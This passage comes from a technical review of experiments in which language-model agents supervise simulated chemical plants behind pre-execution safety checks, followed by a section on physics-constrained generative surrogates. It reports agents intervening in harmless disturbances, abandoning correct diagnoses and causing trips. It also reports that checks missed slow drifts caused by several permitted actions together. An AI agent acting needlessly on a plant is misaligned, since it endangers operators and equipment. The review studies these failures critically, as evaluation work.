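In the remaining three runs, the plant received an order for a product grade with a different proportion of one component. One order raised the proportion from 54 to 65 mol% (per cent of the molecules), and two lowered it to 40 mol%, one of them during a disturbance. The reduced control stayed within its safety limits but could not make the product ordered.

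The type of fault does not reliably show whether it needs action. Alhazmi classed the same type of feed loss as harmless at normal production and dangerous at maximum production. In *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017), that disturbance shut down a plant under Ricker's control after 17 hours and 43 minutes because the stripper level fell too low. Alhazmi adjusted the severity of each disturbance by trial before testing any language model. A plant owner would need to do the same, running each fault without the agent first.

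### Why two comparators were needed

Comparing the model with the full control scheme shows whether it adds anything for a plant whose conventional control already works. A comparison with the reduced control alone makes the model look impressive, because it cuts trips from 15 in 39 runs to none. But the reduced control had lost the two features that deal with exactly these faults, and the model could switch them back on.

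The model could at best draw with the full scheme in this comparison, though, because Alhazmi kept a dangerous scenario only if the reduced control tripped on every seed and the full scheme survived on every seed. This showed that recovery was possible, but it also fixed the scores of the reduced control and the full scheme in advance, at 24 and 39. The test left out faults that full conventional control could not handle, which is where an agent would be most valuable.

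The script tests whether the recovery requires any reasoning. It cuts production when the pressure becomes critical, switches on the two additions when alarms persist, and adjusts the corresponding setpoint when a level alarm sounds. Alhazmi wrote it from general practice before the main runs and did not tune it to the scenarios. It received the same summary of the plant as the model, could take the same actions and had to pass the same check.

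| Supervision | Runs without a trip, of 39 | Runs with the right cause named at least once | Actions per run | Model cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced control alone | 24 | – | – | – |
| Full conventional control | 39 | – | – | – |
| Nine-rule script | 39 | 2 of the 15 dangerous runs | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 39 | 33 | 2.54 | $2.32 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 38 | 32 | 2.82 | $1.31 |
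| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 30 | 3.64 | $0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 29 | 1.85 | $0.07 |

The reasoning effort setting controls how much text a model may generate for itself before it answers. Alhazmi treats Sonnet-5 at high effort as the main model.

If trips are the only measure, these results give a plant no reason to buy a language model. Alhazmi acknowledges that a fixed rule table can reach the same outcome, and that switching on the disabled additions is enough to solve the dangerous scenarios. The reduced control is a somewhat realistic comparison, because operators do leave advanced loops in manual. But a plant in that position could switch the loops back on or install the rule table.

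The main model and full control tied, but 39 runs are too few to show that the two are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the main model being 9 percentage points worse to 9 points better.

Vyas and Mercangöz leave out both comparators. Their baseline is the plant with no supervisor of any kind, which stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios. With three of the four models tested, agents whose proposals had to pass some form of check reduced this to between five and eight. That is a large improvement, but four of the scenarios are single pump failures, from which the plant usually recovers if someone starts the spare pump. A one-line rule could start it, and the same command also helped in several of the multi-fault scenarios. Without a script in the comparison, nobody can tell how many of these stops could have been prevented without a language model. *Safety-Gated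 Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* does compare an agent with conventional control, on a simulated distillation column.

### Production and product quality

In the 15 dangerous runs, the main model took in about 19% less reactant feed than full conventional control. Pressure peaked at 2,774 kPa on average under the model, against 2,797 kPa under full control. The plant trips at 3,000 kPa. The model therefore sacrificed production for an extra 23 kPa of margin, although full control already had about 200 kPa and never tripped the plant.

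The model's instructions partly explain this, because they ranked safety above plant availability, product quality and economics. Alhazmi suggests adding a clause that tells the model to restore production once the plant is safe. Running with 19% less feed is still much better than a shutdown for a plant that lacks working advanced control, but a plant that already has it would lose production by using the model.

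Product quality depended on what the summary given to the model included. The 13.6-point product error described earlier arose when the order lowered the grade from 54 to 40 mol% and nothing else was wrong. The main model took no action on any of the three seeds. No alarm limit was near, and the model apparently did not treat the difference between the product and its target as a problem to solve. The error disappeared once the summary included the deviation from the target.

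When the summary included the deviation, the model switched on the composition trims in all nine product-change runs instead of six, and the average error fell from 4.8 to 0.3 mol%. The repair is simple but slightly worrying, since any calculation that an engineer does not think to include could leave a similar gap. Alhazmi tested the repair on the same three scenarios that had exposed the fault, so it still needs testing on new ones.

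A count of trips would not show any of this. By that measure, all nine runs were successes for the reduced control, even though it was making the wrong product.

### How good the diagnoses were

The main advantage Alhazmi claims for the model over the script is diagnosis. The model identified the true cause in all 15 dangerous runs, while the script identified it in two. A correct diagnosis is useful even when it does not change the immediate response, because the maintenance crew then knows what to repair.

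The scoring was generous, however. A run counted as correct if any one of its diagnoses was right, and some scenarios had two accepted answers in the list of twelve. If a program picked from the list at random at each of $n$ decisions, with $k$ accepted answers, its chance of being scored correct would be

$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{k}{12}\right)^{n}$$

Random guessing would produce at least one accepted diagnosis 29% of the time with one accepted answer and four decisions, and 89% of the time with two accepted answers and all twelve decisions. The model was almost certainly not guessing, but an operator cannot pick the best diagnosis afterwards. The operator sees the first diagnosis, may act on it, and then has to decide what to do when it changes.

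Every model's accuracy on the final diagnosis was lower than its score in the table, so in some runs the model identified the cause and later changed to a wrong diagnosis. Alhazmi attributes the gap to models often reporting other diagnoses before the correct one, but that would explain a wrong first diagnosis, not a wrong final one. A useful test would report how often the first diagnosis is right, how often the final one is right, and how often the model reaches the right answer and keeps it.

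The script is also a weak baseline here, because it responds to alarms without trying to find their cause. A program written for diagnosis would be a fairer comparison. Vyas and Mercangöz tested a diagnostic program based on fixed rules against two small language models. The program ranked a true fault first in 14 of 20 scenarios, GPT-5 nano in 15 and GPT-5 mini in 18. On that evidence, language models have an advantage, but a much smaller one than 15 to 2.

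### Interventions that nobody needed

In the 60 harmless runs, the models intervened 40 times, or 42 by the count in Alhazmi's *Large reasoning models*, although they had instructions to hold back when a disturbance would correct itself. Only one of these runs ended in a trip, so most of the unnecessary actions did no serious harm in the simulation.

On a real plant, harmless disturbances are much more common than dangerous ones, and that changes the arithmetic. Imagine a plant with five dangerous disturbances a year, each of which would cause a trip, and 600 harmless ones. An agent that prevents all five trips but causes one for every 60 harmless disturbances would add

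$$600 \times \frac{1}{60} = 10$$

trips a year, twice as many as it prevents. One trip is a very thin basis for a rate, and it came from GLM-5.2, while the main model caused none in its 15 harmless runs. But the calculation shows why a test that consists mostly of emergencies can make an agent look better than it is. The agent also gets many opportunities to interfere, because its two-hourly routine checks add up to more than 4,000 a year.

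A more capable model may not solve this. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of office-type tasks that differed in a single detail. In one version the model should do the task, and in the other it should refuse or ask, for instance because two records contradict each other. The models were right 80.6% of the time when they should act and 59.1% when they should abstain. Skill at completing tasks was largely unrelated to skill at abstaining. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than their predecessors, whereas newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at abstaining. The models were no more careful when a task would change something than when it would only produce a report.

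Those tasks called for restraint because information was missing or inconsistent, which differs somewhat from a plant that is about to settle by itself. *FixedBench*, the benchmark introduced in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), is closer. It gives coding agents a report of a fault that has already been fixed, and even strong agents frequently change the correct code. The paper also warns that discouraging such changes could make agents fail to complete a half-finished repair. A more reluctant plant agent might similarly fail to act on a fault that needs correcting.

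Engineers can use the paired design of Liu and colleagues to test for both errors, acting unnecessarily and failing to act when needed. They would run each disturbance twice, once at a severity that conventional control can just absorb and once at a severity that it cannot, and give the agent credit only if it handles both runs correctly. An agent that always acts would score zero, as would one that never acts. Alhazmi's two feed-loss cases, at normal and maximum production, already form such a pair.

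### The three trips

Three of the 156 runs with a language model ended in a trip.

The first was Sonnet-5 at low effort, which faced a reactant imbalance at raised production. It diagnosed a sticking valve, switched on the override loops and repeatedly corrected setpoints. The imbalance remained, the stripper filled, and the plant tripped at hour 11.6. With the same scenario and noise, the same model at high effort recognised the imbalance and switched on the composition trims. It also cut production in stages because it expected the trims to disturb the liquid levels. The plant ran for the full 48 hours.

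Alhazmi goes too far in describing this as a matched comparison that isolates the effect of reasoning effort. The seed fixes the measurement noise but not the random choice of words in the model's output, and Alhazmi did not repeat the runs. Another run might have succeeded at low effort or failed at high effort.

The second was the GLM-5.2 run described earlier, in which the model acted to counter a harmless variation in the feed and the stripper drained hours after the model's last action.

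GLM-5.2 also caused the third trip. It correctly diagnosed a reactant imbalance and switched on the trims, which was the right response. It then changed its diagnosis to a loss of feed, which had not occurred, and overfilled the stripper while trying to correct for it.

The stripper level caused all three trips, whereas the dangerous scenarios had tripped the reduced control on reactor pressure. The models had either corrected the reactor problem or had none to correct, but they upset the stripper, which is further downstream. Vyas and Mercangöz found the same pattern in a different plant. When a drum that collects condensed product began to leak, one agent lowered the drum's level setpoint, which drained it faster. The plant stopped at about minute 23 of the run, instead of minute 46 with no agent. In another run, the hydrogen vent was restricted, and an agent kept cutting throughput and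 changing the pressure setpoint. The plant kept running until the fault ended but then stopped because the same drum had run low.

Every action that reached Alhazmi's plant in the three failed runs had passed the pre-execution check. The check tests one action at a time over a six-hour forecast, so it can miss a slow swing that several permitted actions produce together. The second trip came more than six hours after the last action, beyond the end of the forecast. The simulation also does not include the true disturbance, so it can predict a safe outcome for an action that later contributes to a trip.

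Alhazmi tested how much the main model's results depended on the check by removing it. The model again finished all 39 runs without a trip, both without the simulation veto and with no check at all. In the original runs, the veto was never used, and the fixed limits rejected three proposals that were at or just over the limit. Letting those three through did not change the outcomes.

The main model's success therefore did not depend on the check filtering out bad decisions. The experiment provides little evidence of whether the check works, because the main model proposed nothing dangerous for it to stop. Repeating the test with GLM-5.2, whose proposals broke the fixed limits 27 times, would have been more informative, but Alhazmi did not do this. Even without the check, the main model could not move a valve directly and could still test its ideas in the simulator.

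### How little 39 successful runs prove

Suppose the chance of a trip is $p$ in each run and the runs are independent. The probability of seeing no trips in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 39 runs without a trip, the rule of three gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/39, or 7.7%, on the probability of a trip in each run. The test therefore does not rule out one or two trips a year at a plant that faces 20 such situations a year.

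To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 independent runs without a trip. If one run tripped, they would need about 4,700 in total. They could probably afford this, since 3,000 runs at Alhazmi's prices would cost about $7,000 in fees with the main model and just over $200 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Independence is harder to achieve. Alhazmi's 39 runs are 13 scenarios with three sets of measurement noise each, and a model that handles a scenario correctly once will probably do so again. If the three versions of each scenario always gave the same result, the runs would amount to only 13 independent trials, and the plausible trip rate would rise to about 21%. The effective number of trials is somewhere between 13 and 39, since Sonnet-5 at low effort tripped on one version of its scenario but not on the other two. Running the same scenarios 3,000 times would show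 how consistent the model is, but not how it handles unfamiliar faults. To test that, engineers would have to vary the type, size, timing and combination of the disturbances, along with the production rate and the condition of the equipment.

Even then, the rate would apply only to the simulation. Alhazmi tested one simulated plant and notes that no published study has measured how well this kind of control carries over to a real one. Alhazmi added no artificial sensor or actuator faults. No human operators took part either, so the results cannot show whether the model is better or worse than the people it would assist.

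The runs date from July 2026, and the stronger models that have appeared since would probably diagnose faults better. This benchmark could hardly show an improvement in survival, though, because two of the four configurations already have a perfect score. The next test needs faults for which nobody has prepared a control loop or a procedure, as well as faults for which shutting down is the right response. Alhazmi counted every controlled shutdown as a failure, which was fair because every scenario was recoverable, but the results don't show whether the model would shut down a plant when necessary.

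### What to measure besides trips

A plant that repeats this comparison should give the agent, the full conventional control and a simple script the same faults, and record at least the following for each:

- the amount of on-grade product over the whole run, including the recovery period
- the closest approach to every trip limit in every vessel, for as long as the slowest part of the plant takes to settle after the last action
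- the first and last diagnosis, and whether a correct one survived
- actions taken when none was needed, and faults left alone that needed action
- controlled shutdowns, separated into necessary and unnecessary ones
- proposals that the check rejected, with the reason
- the spread of results when the same run is repeated with nothing changed
- the time from the start of the fault to the moment the action reaches the plant

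An agent's response time can determine whether it is usable at all. In the benchmark of Vyas and Mercangöz, a failure of the pump that returns condensed liquid to the distillation column stopped the plant in about seven minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring software took up to two minutes to confirm that fault. One small model, run on a local computer with a simulation check, then took an average of 405 seconds per decision, so its answer would have come after the plant had stopped. The delay did not affect its score because the benchmark's simulated clock pauses while the agent works. The fastest agent took about eight seconds, but its commands were checked only for whether they could be executed.

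Vyas and Mercangöz also combined these measurements into a single sum of money. Their score includes product sales, raw materials, heating and the value of the liquid left in the vessels, plus a charge of $20,000 for each stop. The 18 stops without an agent cost $360,000, about 90% of the total loss of $399,000. Ranking by money is then almost the same as ranking by stops, and an agent that wastes production can still score well. A plant should use its own costs and report production separately, so that a loss like the 19% cut in feed stays visible.

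## Checking generative models that stand in for the plant

An agent at a real site has no exact copy of the plant to test its actions on, so it has to use an approximation, which may be a neural network trained on plant data. The same kind of network can also generate fault records for training a detector, or estimate a quantity that no instrument can measure. Any error in the network carries over into whatever engineers build on it, usually without warning.

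### What the models are for

One use of these models is to estimate quantities that nobody can measure in real time. Reactors that turn farm waste into ingredients for aviation fuel run at 400–900 °C, and Mansouri, Reuthe and colleagues (2026), in *AAOSC*, say that directly measuring the key product concentrations in these reactors is technically infeasible or prohibitively expensive. A soft sensor estimates such a concentration from available readings, such as temperatures and flows.

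Generative models also produce synthetic records of faults that a plant has seldom or never had. Others make forecasts, and *Generative AI and Process Systems Engineering* (Decardi-Nelson, Alshehri and colleagues, 2024) mentions one that followed a batch distillation column with less than 10% deviation from the test data. A surrogate is a network trained to reproduce the results of a slow simulation in much less time. If it gives a single answer for each input, it is not strictly generative, but it fails in much the same ways.

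Mansouri and colleagues, from the Technical University of Denmark and the company SiC Systems, want to combine all of this with control. They start from a 2025 design called Sense, Infer, Control, in which generative models fill the gaps between sensors, and agents act on the result. Its four case studies were motor-racing strategy, soft sensors for large-scale manufacturing, personalised cosmetics and the design of biomanufacturing systems. At least two of these are very different from running a chemical plant. In the 2026 version, sensor agents estimate what instruments can't measure, simulator agents test scenarios on a digital twin, and an executive agent issues corrections.

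The 2026 paper also has four cases. One finds websites that sell counterfeit medicines, and the aviation fuel case is only a concept so far. The case closest to process control uses a simulated plant that makes lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. Mansouri and colleagues ran each fault scenario 500 times on this digital twin, trained fault detectors on the results, and let agents override the conventional controller on the same twin. They report that deviations became significantly shorter but do not say by how much. The detectors only had to recognise faults that the twin had generated, and the researchers acknowledge that the twin does not capture all the differences from a real plant or the long-term drift of sensors.

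The remaining case uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial records while another learns to tell them from real ones. The second network serves as the anomaly detector. Mansouri and colleagues report that it caught more than half of the anomalies without a false alarm. They also report an AUC of 0.41–0.43. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random anomaly as more suspicious than a random normal record, so guessing gives 0.5. The two figures cannot both describe the same ranking, because a detector that catches half the anomalies with no false alarms has an AUC of at least 0.5.

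According to the paper, its scores run in the opposite direction to the usual one. Reversing them gives a respectable 0.57–0.59, but it also raises the simpler baseline from the reported 0.35 to 0.65, above the quantum-enhanced version that the paper presents as an improvement. Mansouri and colleagues call the case a proof of concept, and it is hard to read it as more than that. Mansouri also sits on the board of SiC Systems.

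### How a model generates a plant record

In *Physics-Guided Conditional Diffusion Model for Rare Event Synthesis and Diagnosis*, Siddique, Aryal and Lu (2026) generate records of a reactor in which carbon monoxide and steam react to make hydrogen and give off heat. Each record holds 700 numbers, the values of seven variables (four concentrations, the reactor and coolant temperatures, and the feed flow) at 100 time steps.

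Training a diffusion model starts by spoiling real records with random noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the original record, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 over 1,000 steps, so that hardly anything of the record is left at the end. The network receives the spoiled record, the step number $t$ and a description $c$ of the reactor's condition. It has to predict the noise, and training reduces its squared error:

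$$L_{\text{noise}} = \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2$$

The program starts each new record with 700 random numbers. In each of 1,000 rounds, the network predicts the noise in them, and the program removes a small part of that noise and adds a little fresh noise. By the end, the numbers look like a reactor's history. In Siddique and colleagues' model, $c$ is two numbers that describe how well the cooling system transfers heat and how active the catalyst is, so an engineer can generate a record of a badly fouled reactor.

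A variational autoencoder works differently. One network, the encoder, compresses a record $x$ into a short code $z$, and another, the decoder, turns the code back into a record $\hat{x}$. The encoder outputs a range of likely codes instead of a single one. A common form of the training loss is

$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so the trained program can draw a random code from that curve and decode it into a record of something that never occurred.

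### Why mass and energy need not balance

Neither loss contains a balance equation. Suppose 100 kg/h of liquid flows into a separator and leaves as two streams of 60 and 40 kg/h. A model that outputs 61 and 39 conserves mass, while a model that outputs 61 and 41 adds 2 kg/h of liquid that never entered the separator. Both have a squared error of 2, so training does not favor the first over the second.

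More data of the same kind would bring the model's outputs closer to balancing, but not make them balance exactly. Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, tested this on images altered so that the brightness values always added up to a fixed total, which is mathematically the same kind of rule as a simple mass balance. Although every training image obeyed the rule, between 29% and 38% of the images from three variational autoencoders broke it, as did at least 99.9% of those from diffusion models. These rates count violations of any size beyond the tolerance, so plant engineers should also check how large the violations are. An imbalance of 0.01 kg/h is harmless if the flow meters are only accurate to 1 kg/h.

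### Penalties, projection and physical equations

The simplest remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{noise}} + \lambda L_{\text{physics}}$$

where $L_{\text{physics}}$ grows with the violation and $\lambda$ sets its weight. But the penalty only acts during training. As Mohammadi, Budman and Pulsipher (2026), in *PL-KKT-hPINN*, point out, nothing guarantees that the finished model will obey the equations when someone uses it.

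Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed Diffusion Generative Model for Time-Series Data Synthesis in Dynamic Systems*, penalize rule violations at every denoising step because they expect small violations to build up. The penalties reduced four measures of violation by 30% to 70%, so at least 30% of each remained. The rules were also looser than conservation laws, requiring, for instance, that worn equipment not recover and that readings stay in range.

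Projection changes the answer after the network has produced it. If the balance has the form $Ax + By = b$, with inputs $x$ and outputs $y$, the nearest answer that satisfies it is

$$\tilde{y} = \hat{y} - B^{\mathsf T}(BB^{\mathsf T})^{-1}(B\hat{y} + Ax - b)$$

In the separator example, the outputs of 61 and 41 kg/h together exceed the feed by 2 kg/h. The formula subtracts 1 kg/h from each, giving 60 and 40 kg/h.

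Two papers from 2025 compare these approaches directly. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* uses a small algebra problem with a known equation between the outputs. *Physics-Constrained Flow Matching* uses generators of heat and fluid flows, and compares projection with guidance, which nudges each sample towards the constraint while the model generates it. The flow errors below are in that paper's own units, and the last row gives Li and colleagues' image results for comparison.

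| Test | No constraint | Penalty or guidance | Exact enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problem: average violation | 9.13 | 0.12 | 0.000000035 |
| Algebra problem: mean squared prediction error | 124 | 607 | 76 |
| Heat flow: conservation error | 0.021 | 0.021 | 0 |
| Fluid flow: conservation error | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Diffusion images: share that break the rule | 99.9–100% | – | 0% |

In the algebra problem, the penalty made the violation about 70 times smaller but the prediction error five times larger, because the network had to compromise between the two goals. Li and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy on simulated chemical equipment. With a penalty, the network's average squared error was 14 times that of an ordinary network for a stirred reactor and about 20 times for a distillation system.

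Projection looks best on these numbers, but it guarantees only that the outputs satisfy the equation it is given. Suppose the model predicts flows of 101.5 and 0.5 kg/h for a feed of 100 kg/h. Subtracting 1 from each gives 100.5 and −0.5, which add up to the feed but include a negative flow. Li and colleagues' method mostly avoids this problem by correcting uncertain values more than certain ones. If the variance of the large stream is 100 times that of the small one, the corrected flows are about 99.5 and 0.5 kg/h.

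The formula above doesn't apply directly to energy balances because they multiply flows by temperatures. Mohammadi and colleagues divide the operating range into regions and use a straight-line approximation in each, which leaves a small error. Others repeat the correction until the error is negligible. That used to be slow, but *ENFORCE* (2025) reports a version that, on a distillation problem, is about 50 times faster in use than the original method from the algebra comparison.

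Diffusion models add a difficulty because the balance makes sense only for the finished record, not for the noisy versions along the way. *Predict-Project-Renoise* (2026) warns that repeated projection can systematically bias the samples. *MintFlow* (2026) looks for the smallest change that satisfies the constraint, because a larger one can push the sample away from anything the real system would do. *Physics vs Distributions* (2025) treats physical correctness and resemblance to the data as goals that engineers have to trade off. A plant should measure both after adding a constraint.

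The equation must also hold for the situation being modelled. During a start-up or a fault, liquid accumulates in vessels, so inflow need not equal outflow. If the separator leaks, the missing mass is the evidence of the leak, and a projection that restores the balance would erase it. A detector trained on such records would not learn to recognise leaks from the flows.

A hybrid model keeps the physical equations and lets the network supply only the parts that engineers do not know. For the hydrogen reactor, the energy balance is

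$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{F}{V}(T_f - T) + \frac{(-\Delta H)\,r}{\rho c_p} + \frac{UA}{V\rho c_p}(T_c - T)$$

The terms on the right are the heat carried by the feed, the heat from the reaction and the heat removed by the coolant. $T$, $T_f$ and $T_c$ are the temperatures of the reactor, feed and coolant, $F$ is the feed flow, $V$ the volume, $\Delta H$ the heat of reaction, $\rho$ the density and $c_p$ the heat capacity. A network could estimate only the reaction rate $r$ and the heat-transfer coefficient $UA$. The mass balances would use the same $r$, so each molecule of carbon monoxide that disappears would produce one of carbon dioxide. Violations of the balances should then be no larger than the solver's rounding and step errors.

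A hybrid is therefore the best starting point where engineers trust the equations. A poor estimate of $r$ can still make it badly wrong, giving a temperature curve that conserves energy but misses a runaway. Where the equations are incomplete, projecting onto the few balances that certainly hold is safer than adding a penalty.

Whichever method a plant chooses, engineers should check the output for physically impossible records. For each generated record, they should calculate every mass and energy balance, including accumulation, and compare the worst imbalances with the accuracy of the instruments. They should also look for negative flows and for valves that move faster than real ones can.

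### Outside the training range

Siddique and colleagues trained their model on records in which the heat-transfer coefficient was between 60% and 100% of its clean value and the activation energy between 1.0 and 1.5 times normal. A higher activation energy represents a less active catalyst. They then compared generated records with the simulator's answers at one point inside this range and one slightly outside it:

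| Reactor condition | Temperature error, plain diffusion | Temperature error, with physics penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the range (72% heat transfer, 1.30 × activation energy) | 5.0 K | 4.0 K |
| Outside the range (55% heat transfer, 1.55 × activation energy) | 26.6 K | 3.7 K |

The plain model's error became five times larger a small step outside the range. A test on randomly selected records would not have shown this, because they would all have come from inside the range. Engineers should instead train the model without the data at the edge of the range, such as the most fouled months or the highest production rates, and then test it on that data.

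The physics penalty worked very well here, partly because Siddique and colleagues calculated it with the same simulator that had produced the training and test data. At a real plant, the simulator would be wrong to some degree, and the penalty would pull the generated records towards the simulator's errors. Anyone with such a simulator could also run it directly at 55% heat transfer, but the paper does not compare its generated records with that simpler option.

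Programs that search for the best action make extrapolation more likely. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that an optimiser may move into regions where a surrogate has seen little data. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that a very low coolant flow is safe and cheap, the optimiser will tend to choose that flow. An agent that tries out actions on a surrogate has the same problem, and a check that uses the same surrogate will not catch the mistake, which is a shared-model failure.

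### Rare events that never appear in the batch

Suppose a plant has 100,000 training windows, each a short stretch of operating data, and 10 of them show a runaway reaction. A generator that reproduces this frequency perfectly will produce a runaway with probability 1 in 10,000. The chance that a batch of 10,000 independent samples contains none at all is

$$\left(1-\frac{10}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 37\%$$

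A detector trained only on such a batch has no examples of a runaway to learn from, so it will assign a real runaway to whichever class looks most similar, which might be "normal".

Testing the detector on the batch would be worse, because the result would look good even if the detector missed every runaway. A program that never raises an alarm would be 100% accurate if the batch contained no runaways, and 99.99% accurate if it contained one. The figure that matters is recall, the share of runaways that the detector catches. It cannot be calculated from zero cases, and one case can only give 0% or 100%.

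A batch of about 30,000 samples would have a 95% chance of containing at least one runaway, and a million samples would contain about 100. But those 100 would be variations on the original 10 windows, and all 10 may come from a single incident. Engineers should therefore count incidents as well as windows, and keep all windows from one incident in either the training data or the test data. A real generator may produce runaways less often than they occur in the original data. Decardi-Nelson and colleagues note that adversarial networks can collapse into producing nearly identical outputs, and rare cases are then easily lost.

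Asking the model specifically for the rare condition gets around its rarity, and Siddique and colleagues measured how much this helps. They sorted reactor records into four classes, from "normal" to "disaster", and trained a detector on each of three different sets. They tested it each time on the same 700 simulated records, 190 of which were disasters.

| Disaster records in the training set | Disasters recognised, of 190 |
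|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 415 from plain diffusion | 39 |
| 415 from diffusion with the physics penalty | 175 |

When trained without disaster records, the detector classified all 190 disasters as "extreme", the next most serious class, so operators would still have received an alarm. Plain diffusion supplied as many disaster records as the physics-guided model but helped far less, so the number of synthetic examples is a poor measure of whether a detector is ready.

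The "disaster" class is also milder than its name suggests. The formula that assigns the classes gives 40% of its weight to low hydrogen output and 20% each to temperature, fouling and catalyst condition. A reactor with a nearly spent catalyst can score badly without any danger of a runaway.

False alarms need a separate calculation because disasters made up more than a quarter of the test records but are very rare in a real plant. With the physics-guided data, none of the 331 normal or slightly abnormal records set off a disaster alarm. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/331, or 0.9%. If one window in 10,000 is a real disaster, a 0.9% rate would produce about 90 false alarms for each real disaster, and operators would soon stop believing the alarms.

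Poor synthetic data can make fault detection less accurate. Wang and colleagues trained fault detectors for a chemical process on equal parts of real and synthetic data. When the synthetic data came from their own generator, accuracy was 13% higher than with real data alone, and 117% and 131% higher than when it came from two other generators. Those percentages imply that adding the other generators' data cut accuracy to about half of what real data alone achieved, although elsewhere the paper says only that such data brought little or no benefit.

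The usual safeguard is to train on synthetic data and test on real data, as *FaultDiffusion* (2025) does for models trained on only a few examples of each fault. A plant should report the result separately for each fault, because an average over all records mostly reflects normal operation. The test must use real incidents that were not in the generator's training data. If a plant has had only one runaway, it can use that record to train the generator or to test it, but not both, so a physical simulation is probably a better source of runaway records than a generative model.

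### Misplaced confidence

A soft sensor displays a number even when its training data included no similar conditions, and a generated record from far outside the training range can look as smooth as any other. Some models also output an uncertainty estimate, but that estimate can be wrong too.

Li and colleagues trained two versions of a model to predict the electric charges of atoms in porous crystals. Both versions exactly satisfied the physical rule that the charges must add up to zero, and their average errors were almost the same, 0.0245 and 0.0248. But on a score that penalizes confident mistakes, where lower is better, the slightly more accurate version got more than 10 million and the other got −252. The most likely explanation is that the more accurate version assigned almost no uncertainty to any value. An engineer who checked only the accuracy and the physical rule would have preferred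 that version.

Engineers can test the stated uncertainty by comparing it with later measurements. If a soft sensor gives a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time, about 90% of the laboratory results should fall inside it. Engineers need to check this separately for each operating condition. For example, a sensor might be tested on 200 laboratory samples, 180 from a clean reactor and 20 from a fouled one. If its ranges contain 170 of the clean-reactor results and 10 of the fouled-reactor results, the overall figure is 90%, but its ranges miss half the results from the fouled reactor.

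### Ageing equipment

A model that passes all these tests describes the plant as it was when the data were recorded. If deposits later reduce the heat-transfer coefficient by 30%, the coolant removes 30% less heat at the same temperature difference. A surrogate trained on the clean reactor will still predict the old amount, so it will recommend too little cooling or too much feed.

Random splits also hide this problem, because they put records from the same week into both the training and the test data. It is better to train the model on, say, the first two years of data and test it on the third, month by month. Engineers should look at the direction of the errors as well as their size. If the forecast temperature is 0.5 K too low in January, 1 K in March and 2 K in June, the model is drifting even if each error is within tolerance. Engineers have to repeat the comparison for as long as the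 model is in use, and again after each cleaning or change of catalyst, when the plant suddenly returns to a state that a recently updated model may no longer predict well.

Fouling also pushes the plant towards actuator saturation, a state these models handle badly, in which the coolant valve is fully open and the temperature loop can no longer compensate. Wang and colleagues list saturation among the effects that remain difficult for their method, because the plant's behaviour changes abruptly there. A forecast based on past data can look accurate up to that limit, so the test data should include records from both sides of it.

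## Checking each proposed action before it is carried out

Even an approximate simulation can reveal a bad setpoint before it is applied to the real reactor, so engineers place a check between the agent and the controls. In some experiments from 2026, such checks prevented shutdowns. But one check also rejected the correct target in every run at one operating point, and elsewhere approved the first steps of a drift that took the product far from its specification.

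### The loop from proposal to fallback

Suppose the reactor's coolant valve sticks almost shut. A typical loop then has six steps:

1. The agent writes its proposal in a fixed format, for instance a new setpoint for the feed flow and a reason. Software cannot test an instruction like "ease off a little".
2. A rule check compares the proposal with written lists. The setpoint has to exist, the value has to lie in its permitted range, and the agent needs authority over it in the plant's present mode.
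3. A simulation starts from the current temperatures, levels and valve positions, with the stuck valve included, and runs forward with the new setpoint.
4. If the simulated reactor stays within its limits and recovers in time, the check accepts the proposal. Otherwise it returns a reason, such as a temperature limit crossed after eight minutes.
5. The agent reads the reason and tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
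6. When the attempts run out, the fallback takes over.

Vyas and colleagues allow five retries for this fault, then hand control to a pre-programmed policy. They count every run with a handover as a failure, even if the reactor keeps working, so their success rates measure the agent's performance, not the plant's safety.

Other designs have weaker fallbacks. Most versions of Vyas and Mercangöz's *OperAItor* send no new command after four rejected proposals. This works if the plant can recover without intervention, but a fault such as a leaking drum will continue. Their simulation check instead picks the best rejected proposal, provided that its forecast outcome is better than that of doing nothing. In one set of runs, the check accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3% of decisions, so the plant's recovery depended heavily on retries and this fallback.

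Sometimes no permitted action is good enough. In four of the 20 *OperAItor* scenarios, the condenser loses most of its cooling, and no single action that Vyas and Mercangöz evaluated kept the plant within its limits. The agent should then propose calling the operator or shutting down, so the format in step 1 has to include that option.

### What retries can repair

Vyas and Mercangöz ran an early test of this loop on abstract puzzles in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025). Each puzzle was a state machine, a list of operating modes with the permitted moves between them. The model had to find a route from a faulty mode to the normal one, and the check tested each move in the route and reported any that were forbidden. The paper reports 180 random machines, but its tables list ten sizes with 20 machines each, which makes 200.

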